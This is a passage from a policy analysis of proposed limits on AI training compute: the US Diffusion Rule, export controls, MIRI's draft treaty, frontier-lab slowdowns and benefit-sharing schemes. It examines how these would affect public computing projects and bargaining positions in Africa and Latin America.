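| Registration and inspection | Owners declare clusters above a certain size; inspectors visit | Cloud companies and, if the size is small, universities |
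| Supplier licensing or denial | The exporting government approves or refuses sales | Buyers the supplier distrusts; countries without chipmakers |
| Slowdown of the leading laboratories | Company promises or national laws, with outside evaluators | A handful of American companies |

A training cap has to be combined with the other designs, because nobody can count a model's operations from outside the data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a "pause button" on AI training, describes two ways to enforce a cap. Governments could restrict who gets enough chips for a large training run, or control how large data centres set up and use their chips.

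Whether a limit would reach these countries also depends on how it defines training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement about whether to count only a model's initial training or also later fine-tuning and use. The broader definition would affect countries that mostly adapt existing models much more than the narrower one would.

### The American cap on chips per country

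The United States briefly capped chips by country. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips without restriction, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of the 18 was in Africa or Latin America.

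Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports of AI Chips* lists Sudan, Venezuela and Zimbabwe in the most restricted group. The Commerce Department based this group on US arms embargoes, so the group also included Libya, Somalia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cuba and Nicaragua. Every other country in the two regions was in the middle group, where the cap applied.

The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts this to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the conversion is right:

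790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

This was a limit on all the chips a country could install by the end of 2027, not an annual allowance. Newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have imported only about 22,000 of them.

Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. Brazil might have found such an agreement hard to combine with buying from Huawei.

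The table compares the cap with some of the largest projects in the two regions. For projects without a GPU count, it uses an estimate based on the earlier assumptions about price and power.

| Project | Accelerators | Share of a 50,000-GPU cap |
|---|---|---|
| Macaíba, Brazil | 3,000–4,000 | 6–8% |
| Coatlicue, Mexico, as announced | 14,480 | 29% |
| Nigeria's $750 million investment target | 15,000 | 30% |
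| Olkaria, Kenya, first 100 megawatts | 40,000 | 80% |
| Stargate Argentina | Over 300,000 | Over 600% |
| Olkaria, full 1,000 megawatts | 400,000 | 800% |

The public machines would have fitted easily under the cap. Malagon and colleagues used the cap as one test of their options for a national language model in Brazil or Mexico, and none came close to it. Even the higher estimate of about 1,290 H100s, based on DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, would have fitted within a single exempt order.

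Only the giant private data centres would have exceeded the cap, and their owners had ways to avoid it. A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for trusted status, which would let it build in most of the world. It could then put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25% in all such countries together, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A trusted company with a million GPUs could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Kenya without using any of Kenya's allowance.

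Cassava would have had trouble using this route. Its headquarters are in the United Kingdom, one of the allies, but it wants to put nearly all its GPUs in Africa, far more than the 25% limit allowed. It could instead have applied for a second kind of approval that covered one country at a time. Hughes Hubbard & Reed, another law firm, explains that each approved company had its own allowance in each country, separate from the country's cap. The allowance started at 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s, and rose to just over 5 billion, or about 320,000 H100s, by 2027.

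A single approved company in Nigeria could thus have imported more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers there combined. But approval required strong security for data, staff and supply chains, including meeting a demanding American government standard for cloud services, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS). Microsoft already sells cloud services that meet that standard. Meeting it would have been expensive for a new African cloud company, so the rule gave large foreign operators an advantage over local ones.

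*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the rule's three groups of countries to first class, coach and no ticket. The comparison describes the rule's politics better than its practical effect. Most African and Latin American governments had no plans to buy anywhere near 50,000 GPUs, but the rule still ranked them below 18 richer countries and let the US government decide whether they could ever have more.

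Kenya warned in its AI strategy, published in March 2025 while the rule was on the books, that export controls could limit its access to GPUs. Governments that did not complain publicly did not necessarily agree with the rule. Officials had little reason to put diplomatic effort into opposing it, because the cap was far above most countries' needs and the administration that wrote the rule left office within a week of issuing it.

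In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and promised to repeal and replace it. The United States therefore never tested a country cap in practice.

### American and Chinese export controls since then

When the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule, it removed the country caps but left older export controls in place. Under rules from October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to countries under US arms embargoes and to some others, including Egypt. They generally did not need one for Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil or Mexico. Neighbouring countries can therefore face very different licensing rules, and a supplier government can change those rules without negotiating with the countries affected.

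Congress may add more controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, backs three bills that would do so, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). China is the main target, but the Chip Security bill could affect everyone who buys American chips. As introduced in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. This would make smuggling harder, and it would also let a foreign government check where the chips in a publicly owned Brazilian or Nigerian machine are.

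On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

The proposal matters most for Brazil's project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek. The Chinese catalogue covers technology rather than finished goods, so it probably would not stop Huawei from selling Brazil a computer. But Lusa reports that the partnership also includes technology transfer, which Beijing might restrict. The draft lists design technology for advanced AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon in one package, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for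 export controls* (2026).

The ministry promised simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. The Rio project may not qualify, because a Brazilian public body is in charge of it. The draft also exempts access to Chinese AI through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which let customers' software use a model on the developer's machines. Foreign customers would therefore find it easier to use Chinese AI remotely than to get the technology behind it. Both the United States and China now have rules that could limit what Brazil gets.

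### Training caps of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26

To see whether a machine could exceed a training cap, multiply its peak speed by the fraction it can sustain and by the length of the training run. If Macaíba ran at 40% of its announced speed for 90 days, it would perform:

(7.2 × 10^18) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That holds if the announced speed is for 16-bit numbers. If it is for 4-bit numbers, the total for 16-bit training would be at most about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. Cassava's site in Cape Town has about 2,000 GPUs. If each peaks at 10^15 operations per second, as an H100 does, the site would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

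| Machine | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 accelerators, from one Chilean grant | 5 × 10^23 | 165 days | 4.5 years | 45 years |
| Cassava, Cape Town | 6 × 10^24 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| Macaíba, if its speed is for 4-bit numbers | 5.6 × 10^24 | 16 days | 161 days | 4.4 years |
| Macaíba, if its speed is for 16-bit numbers | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4 days | 40 days | 13 months |
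| Coatlicue, with as many GPUs as announced | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2 days | 21 days | 7 months |

These times assume the whole machine works on one model at 40% of its peak speed. Public machines have many users, so a project that got a quarter of Macaíba would take four times as long.

A cap of 10^26 operations per training run would not affect the public machines. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number, but only to decide which companies had to report their training runs. No African or Latin American government has announced a training run close to that size. Stargate Argentina could reach 10^26 operations in about ten days, but only if its owners built it in full and used all of it for training.

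Coatlicue and perhaps Macaíba could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP within weeks, but their governments have no evident plans to do so. Malagon and colleagues assumed that a useful national model would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of that cap.

A cap of 10^24, by contrast, would ban the model that Malagon and colleagues had in mind, and Cassava's existing site could exceed it in about two weeks. Governments could still use their machines for fine-tuning, inference, scientific work and smaller models, because the cap applies to each model and not to the machine's total work. But they could not use them for the most ambitious project their supporters have proposed.

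### The draft treaty's limits

The most detailed proposal for a low cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead it, and the researchers want nearly every other country to join.

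The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The researchers describe these numbers as guesses that need more study. They set the 10^24 cap slightly below the training compute of leading models in August 2025 to leave a safety margin.

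The jobs from earlier examples would fare as follows:

| Job | FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on Swahili | 5 × 10^19 | Allowed without approval |
| Latam-GPT, if trained on 300 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch | 7 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval |
| Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |

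The treaty would ban Latam-GPT but allow a new model that takes five times as much computation. This is because developers had often already used more than 10^24 FLOP on the older models, so extra training could make a powerful model stronger. Latam-GPT would only just exceed the limit. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model on up to about 240 billion tokens would have been legal. Most fine-tuning is far smaller than that, so governments that adapt models for local languages could usually continue doing so.

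The approval process would be intrusive. Before a Chilean laboratory could train the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit the site, check the code and data, and agree in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. They could not take any data away, which should reassure a government that wants to keep its citizens' records in the country.

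The caps could also tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The treaty would restrict AI research to slow this down. If progress continued anyway and the treaty's technical body lowered the cap to match, the cap would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after a year, which would ban the 8-billion-parameter model too.

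The body could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology. There would be a good case for exempting Coatlicue's weather models, but a weaker one for a general-purpose Portuguese language model.

The limit on unmonitored clusters would affect far more institutions than the training cap. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Scher and colleagues chose this size partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

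A university can easily exceed the limit. A single standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s has the computing power of about 18 H100s. The cluster that Mexico's largest university set out to buy in April 2026 would need about 45 H100s to reach its minimum speed. The 175 accelerators from a Chilean grant would be 11 times the limit. Côte d'Ivoire's supercomputer would probably not be covered, even though Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of what the rule covers. Its 24 old K80s have less than 3% of the computing power allowed.

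Each country would have 120 days to list its clusters, with the number, type and location of the chips, and would then have to update the list every 90 days. It would need permission to move chips. Inspectors would monitor the machines continuously, in person or with cameras and power measurements. If they couldn't confirm that an owner was following the rules, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

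The treaty's technical body could also limit training by slowing the connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than inference does. If it did this at Macaíba, Brazil would have a machine that could run existing models but not train large new ones efficiently.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their machines, and they argue that monitoring allows people to keep using AI chips safely. But the treaty could take away much of the control that governments hope to gain through ownership. Its governing council would initially consist of the United States and China, and inspectors might install devices that let the council disable chips remotely. Brazil could own a machine, house it at home and run it with Brazilian staff, but still need permission from the United States and China for a large training run.

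A larger cluster limit would avoid most of these problems. A limit of 10,000 H100s, for example, would exempt Macaíba and Cassava's current site but include Coatlicue as announced. Scher and colleagues consider a phased approach in which countries declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s first, then those with more than 10,000, and so on. But they would still want to lower the limit to 16 H100s eventually, because a country with many small hidden clusters might be able to connect them for a banned training run, and each is much harder to find than a huge data centre.

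The treaty would also restrict chip sales to countries that refuse to join. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but would refuse sales to non-members by default. A non-member could still rent monitored chips abroad, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too if necessary. No country in Africa or Latin America makes its own advanced accelerators, so if one refused to join, its machines would slowly go out of date.

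Even between members, sales of equipment for making AI chips would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could block Kenya's planned AI chip factory.

An order of 1,700 H100s was small enough not to need a licence under the American Diffusion Rule. The same chips would be 106 times the draft treaty's cluster limit, and in 90 days they could perform five times as many operations as its training cap allows. The limits differ because the American rule was meant to keep the largest AI projects in friendly countries, while the treaty is meant to stop everyone from building more capable general-purpose AI.

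### Slowing only the leading laboratories

Two American companies have proposed limits that would barely affect public machines in Africa or Latin America. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law that would require AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wants speed limits on using AI to build better AI, but he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In an earlier essay, he asked the United States to keep its export controls on China.

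*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a speed limit in the form of a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. This would restrict what a company does with its own best model, and a university in Nairobi that trains a small language model has no comparable model to withhold.

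The same proposals would let the US government block the release of a model it considered too dangerous. Customers in Lagos or Bogotá, like everyone else, would then have no access to the model, although their governments would have had no say in the decision.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November 2026. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. They want AI companies to agree on a series of thresholds and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

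Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limit would apply to an AI's ability, so it would not restrict the size of anyone's computer. At first it would affect only a few companies, because training a model near the frontier still takes far more computing power than these governments plan to buy. If better algorithms made such models cheap to train, the same limit could eventually apply to a public laboratory in Brazil.

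Whether the slowdown stays within the leading companies depends partly on how long it needs to last. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland believes this would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. He favours a pause in AI research while governments try to negotiate one. If he is right about the time needed, a slowdown that begins with a few American companies would have to spread to other countries, and African and Latin American governments would face limits that aren't in the companies' current proposals.

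### Prices, cloud access and open models

Even a limit that exempts every machine in these regions could affect them through the market, where it might raise or lower chip prices. A high training cap might reduce the leading companies' demand for chips, so prices could fall and some existing chips might become available to others. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they sold or rented out a twentieth of it to other users, that would be about 3.6% of the world's total, slightly more than the share Brookings gives for Africa and Latin America together.

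The draft treaty could push prices up instead, because it would let the American-Chinese council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. The limit is meant to allow for replacements and modest growth without letting any country build up a stockpile. It would be hardest on countries with almost no GPUs, which would need new chips from a restricted supply, while a company with a million GPUs could carry on with replacements. If scarcity doubled the price of an accelerator to $100,000, the full budget for a Chilean project would buy about 87 instead of 175.

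A high cap might barely affect cloud customers, but a low one would require providers to check what their larger customers were doing with rented chips. The Swahili fine-tuning job is 200 times smaller than the draft treaty's threshold for approval, so a start-up doing similar work should not need permission. It might still have to prove its identity and describe its work, because someone could otherwise split a banned training run among many small accounts.

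Limits on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt, could do more harm than higher prices, because projects such as Latam-GPT build on an existing open model. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict the publication of open models. China's draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for new open-source exports. These terms are fairly generous, but they could still give the Chinese government influence over future releases, which matters because many of the best open models are Chinese.

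Under the draft treaty, people could keep using the open models they had already downloaded, since Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could take them back. Developers could not replace them with models above the cap. This would hurt users hoping for better free models, but it would also stop the leading companies from moving further ahead with larger training runs. A country that relies on open models would probably fall behind more slowly than it does now.

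These governments would be worst off if a low training cap came into force after companies had stopped publishing their best models. The governments would have only older models to adapt, and the cap would prevent them from training models comparable to the unpublished ones, however many chips they owned.

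## On what terms might these governments accept a limit?

Most African and Latin American governments would probably bargain over a limit on compute. They would have little reason to fight a high training cap, but they would want something in return for accepting inspections, export rules or a low cap. This is an inference from what they buy and ask for, because they barely discuss such a limit in their documents. The African Union mentions "existential risks" without proposing a cap, and Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt all seek more computing power in their plans. The South African government came closest to stating terms, in September 2026.

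### South Africa's proposal

On 13 September, President Cyril Ramaphosa told a BRICS summit in New Delhi that the group should set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he wanted principles of human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and stronger safeguards as AI becomes more capable. In the same sentence he asked for "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" in developing countries. He did not mention computing power or say that South Africa would reject the safeguards if the investment never came.

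Ramaphosa's reasons were largely about safety. According to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), he listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that "may become difficult for human beings to control", and said leaders should listen to AI developers' own warnings. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that South Africa agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI companies should face outside audits and government oversight.

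South Africa's ambassador to the United Nations, Mxolisi Nkosi, went a little further before that month's General Assembly. *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI could have "a devastating impact" without guardrails, and that technology companies had themselves called for slower development. Nkosi used those calls to argue for a global framework, but did not ask for a slowdown himself.

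A BRICS mechanism would have a serious gap, because the United States is not a member. It could evaluate the leading American models only as far as the companies let it.

Eswatini's prime minister also wants more than voluntary principles, as he told the UN meeting in Geneva. In Latin America, the best-known supporters of strong limits have been outside government. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Pope Francis, who was Argentine, called for a binding treaty on AI in 2023. Neither made a cap on computing power his main demand.

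### Support, indifference or opposition

A government might support a cap on training compute because it would restrain the richest companies first. Suppose a treaty limited every training run to 10^26 FLOP. Brazil's planned machine in Macaíba could perform up to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the largest legal training run would use about 4.5 times as much computation. Without the cap, a company that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and used four times as much a year later would go from about 45 times the machine's 90-day total to about 180 times.

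Poorer countries also have their own interest in safety. Dennis, Manning and colleagues point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that AI-enabled attacks could do more harm in countries with fewer resources to respond.

But a training cap would leave much of the gap in place. A company with a million GPUs could still run far more copies of its models than Brazil could. And if the cap delayed better AI, it would delay the medical and educational uses that these governments hope for. No African or Latin American government has asked for a cap. In submissions to the UN, governments put help with skills and infrastructure ahead of safety.

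These governments are more likely to be indifferent if the cap is high. No public machine planned in either region would come near 10^26 FLOP in a normal project, and foreign ministries with few AI specialists have more urgent things to negotiate. Still, a government that ignores the talks may regret it, because a limit that seems irrelevant when diplomats draft it could matter a few years later. Nigeria, for example, went from planning research centres in 2024 to seeking hyperscale investors in 2026. MIRI's draft treaty would also cover even small university clusters.

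Opponents could argue that a low cap would preserve today's ranking. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. A Brazilian laboratory would be barred from training an equivalent, possibly for decades.

The treaty's research rules could be even harder on countries with few chips. Inspectors would check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods. A laboratory in Nairobi with 20 GPUs needs ways to train models with less compute, but the treaty would forbid much of the research that could find them. Work on narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

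Foreign inspectors would be a further problem. BRICS leaders want global rules for AI to respect sovereignty and operate within national regulations. Brazil's nuclear history suggests it takes sovereignty seriously. It stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 30 years, until 1998, largely because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In 2004, it screened parts of its uranium centrifuges from international inspectors to protect the design.

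These governments have accepted strict limits on a dangerous technology before, even while complaining that the limits were unequal. Brazil eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and Africa and Latin America are both nuclear-weapon-free zones by treaty. Opposition to an AI cap would also be weaker while good open models were available. Both models that Scher and colleagues mention are free to download, so Brazil could use them without training its own.

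### Why bargaining is more likely

A bargain would suit governments that want more from AI but have no plans to compete with the leading companies. They would give up something they weren't going to do anyway, such as training a model with 10^26 FLOP, in return for something they want now. Ramaphosa's speech paired safeguards with investment in this way. Chile wants a similar exchange with data-centre companies. Kenya has shown that it can reject bad terms, as it did over the Olkaria data centre.

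None of these governments has said what it would want in exchange for accepting a limit. The Group of 77 and China asks for voluntary finance, a weak opening position for a group that could make its support conditional. African and Latin American governments also want different things, so a supplier could win them over one at a time, starting with those that ask for the least.

Five Latin American governments have joined Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain pact. By August the pact had 24 signatories, none of them African (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested*). That month, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the country would side with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side*). A few weeks later, Ramaphosa backed China's AI plan for BRICS (Patel, 2026, *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics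 AI plan, warns against risks*), so South Africa's neutrality evidently doesn't rule out supporting particular Chinese proposals.

African governments can also agree on a common position through the African Union, while Latin America has no body that regularly negotiates for all its governments. A joint African demand for affordable access therefore seems more plausible than a joint Latin American one.

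The table guesses at individual positions from what each government is buying or asking for.

| Government | Cap of 10^26 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Likely main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Indifference | Opposition, because it would block a large national model | Freedom to buy from both China and the United States |
| Argentina | Some concern about Stargate | Opposition | Room for large private data centres |
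| Mexico | Indifference | Bargaining | An exemption for scientific computing |
| Kenya | Indifference | Bargaining | Affordable access and protection from export controls |
| Nigeria | Indifference | Bargaining | No low limit on chip imports |
| South Africa | Support | Bargaining | Investment in its own AI capacity |
| Lesotho | Indifference | Indifference | Guaranteed access to finished models |

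### Chips for Peace

Researchers have proposed this kind of exchange for several years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested an international body that would give member countries access to safe, advanced AI if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared such deals to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty it crudely described as payment for genetic resources.

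The best-known version is O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024). It is named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to form the core of an agreement that most other states could join. He estimates that these countries contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, so they could withhold chips from states that refused to join.

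Under O'Keefe's proposal, member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and stop non-members from getting high-risk models or the means to build them. If Kenya joined, it would have to apply common safety standards to any frontier model developed or used in the country, monitor its largest computing providers, and probably adopt its own export controls. National law would still govern models without dangerous capabilities, such as a small Swahili model.

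In return, Kenya could choose from several kinds of help:

- subsidised use of leading models
- assistance with adapting those models to local needs
- computing capacity reserved for inference
- training and other support for its own AI sector
- cash.

The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute. O'Keefe doesn't say how much, and he admits that arms control bodies often run short of money. But he thinks the offer must be ambitious, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also wants recipient countries to be "in the driver's seat" when negotiators decide what to share, and to help shape the whole agreement from the start.

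An international body would set the standards, and each country would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would then check compliance. One of O'Keefe's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. From February 2023 to October 2025, South Africa and Nigeria were both on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. The listing was unwelcome, but each country got an action plan and time to carry it out, which is a better procedure than a sudden loss of access.

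A country expelled from Chips for Peace would lose its supply of frontier hardware and software. This gives members a reason to comply, but it also means joining could deepen the dependence that Kenya and Brazil want to reduce.

China is the plan's other difficulty. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should join, and accepts that if it stayed out, an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement. Brazil is already buying from Huawei. If members had to stop such purchases, Brazil would need a very good offer to join.

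### What rich countries could share

Dennis and colleagues examine the options in more detail. They divide them into resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money.

| What recipients get | Who might pay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, data, training for engineers | Governments, development banks, philanthropists, cloud companies | Computing time is of little use without skilled staff and reliable internet |
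| Free or cheaper use of models | Exporting governments, AI companies | The supplier can withdraw it |
| Cash, or grants from a global fund | AI companies, taxpayers in rich countries | Donors often break promises |

Recipients might promise to follow safety standards, help enforce export controls, or stay out of a race to build advanced AI. They might also give the supplier diplomatic support on other issues. Dennis and colleagues think that a credible promise of a share of the benefits could make racing less attractive, because losing the race would be less damaging. But they warn that sharing the technology itself could make racing more attractive by giving a country that was far behind a realistic chance of catching up.

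Access to models may be worth more to ordinary people than access to chips. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of Anthropic's Claude through its API cost about $18 a month. At that price, access for a million teachers and nurses would cost $216 million a year. The United States and its partners had pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen since.

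American strategists have their own reasons to prefer this option. CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government support useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", and names Brazil as a potential partner. A supplier that thinks this way might pay for Brazilian hospitals to use American models but resist helping Brazil train its own. Brazil's spending suggests it wants to do both.

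*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes an arrangement closer to what these governments ask for. Public computing centres, some shared between countries, would have an explicit duty to serve developing countries, and development banks and donors would help pay. Independent reviewers would check that projects in the public interest came first. Users could move their work elsewhere, which would give them some protection if a centre changed its terms.

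Governments could pay for computing time with a tax instead of relying on donors. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest that each government tax the tokens that AI models process for consumers in its country. If Kenyans spent $200 million a year on such services, a 10% tax would raise $20 million. At $3 an hour, that would rent about 6.7 million H100-hours, enough to run 760 GPUs all year. At the average African price, it would be enough for about 170.

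Kenya would not need a treaty to introduce this tax, and could spend the money on anything. But companies might pass the cost on to customers, and people who run open models on their own machines would be hard to tax. Irwin and colleagues also consider the objection that the leading AI countries could veto such taxes. The United States has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes before, so Kenya might want a treaty to protect its right to collect the money.

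### Could shared compute weaken the limit?

Sharing compute could undermine a cap if recipients used it to exceed the limit. The earlier example of dividing compute among African Union members involved a fund of 10 million GPU-hours a year. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A group that controlled all of it could train a model with about 14 times the compute allowed by the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

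Split equally among 55 countries, the same hours would give each about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. No country could exceed the cap alone, but four could by pooling their shares. Even the whole fund could not exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The objection is therefore serious mainly when the cap is low and the donated compute is concentrated in a few countries.

Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing time on cloud machines, because providers can check whether a customer is running a model or training a large one. Controls built into future chips might allow the same check on machines that recipients own, but they need much more research. A rich country could also offer finished models through an interface without handing over copies.

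These safeguards would somewhat reduce the recipients' independence. A health ministry might not want an American company to monitor its work, even if the company looked only at patterns of use and not patient records. As a compromise, a local auditor could check small workloads and send only suspicious or very large ones to an international body.

### Could a supplier take the access back?

Cloud access appeals to donors partly because they can adjust or withdraw it, which is also its main danger for recipients. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could build public services around a shared model and then be threatened with losing access unless its government changed an unrelated policy. They also warn that a powerful state could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to relax its own restrictions as a "benefit".

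The American Diffusion Rule came close to this when it offered to double a country's chip cap in return for aligned policies. But such an offer may be worth little. Less than four months after the rule appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the new administration intended to repeal it. A government that had spent those months rewriting its export laws to earn the larger cap would have gained nothing.

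Access can also disappear without hostile intent. In 2021, India halted most exports of COVID-19 vaccines when its own cases surged, and African countries went without doses they had expected through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. A country with a sudden shortage of AI chips might likewise suspend access it had promised to others.

Rich countries could make their promises more reliable by paying in advance. For example, they could deposit enough money with a development bank to rent the 10 million GPU-hours a year for two years. At the May 2026 world average of $7.32 an hour, the deposit would be about $146 million. If a supplier withdrew, the bank would use the money to rent machines elsewhere. This would protect recipients against losing one supplier, but not against a joint American and Chinese decision to cut them off.

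Copies of models on machines inside the recipient country would offer better protection, since nobody could easily take them back. But a government could also keep them after breaking the agreement. O'Keefe says that benefit sharing must empower recipients without rewarding those who defect. The best solution may be to place older, well-tested models on local machines and provide the most powerful ones remotely. A cut-off would then make public services worse but not stop them.

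### Terms that negotiators could test

The priorities in national strategies and joint declarations suggest six terms. Each has a practical test that a government could apply to a draft treaty.

| Term | Possible wording | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small public machines | Public clusters below 10,000 H100s need no foreign approval for work under the cap | Could Macaíba train a legal model without asking Washington or Beijing? |
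| Guaranteed inference | A fixed number of GPU-hours or tokens each year | Did users receive them, at the agreed price? |
| More than one supplier | No penalty for buying permitted chips from any member | Could Brazil buy from both Nvidia and Huawei? |
| No cut-off without a procedure | An outside panel and two years' notice, except in an emergency | Could a supplier stop deliveries the same day over a trade dispute? |
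| Leading states first | The United States and China accept limits and inspections before others | Are their largest data centres under inspection when other countries' duties begin? |
| A vote | Changes to the cap need support from each region | Could the two largest powers lower the cap alone? |

The exemption would be easy to grant under a high cap and very hard under a low one. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than three days to reach 10^24. A treaty with the lower cap would need some way to inspect clusters of this size.

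Regional inspectors might make this more acceptable. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency that inspects both countries' nuclear facilities, alongside international inspectors. A similar body for AI could check Macaíba without giving American or Chinese officials regular access. The United States and China would still want proof that the regional inspectors were competent and honest.

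The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a good precedent for starting with the leading states. It gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply, and a fund from richer countries covered their additional costs. Ten years would be far too long for AI if a dangerous model soon became cheap to train. It would be safer to apply the training cap to everyone at once and allow a delay of one or two years for inspections.

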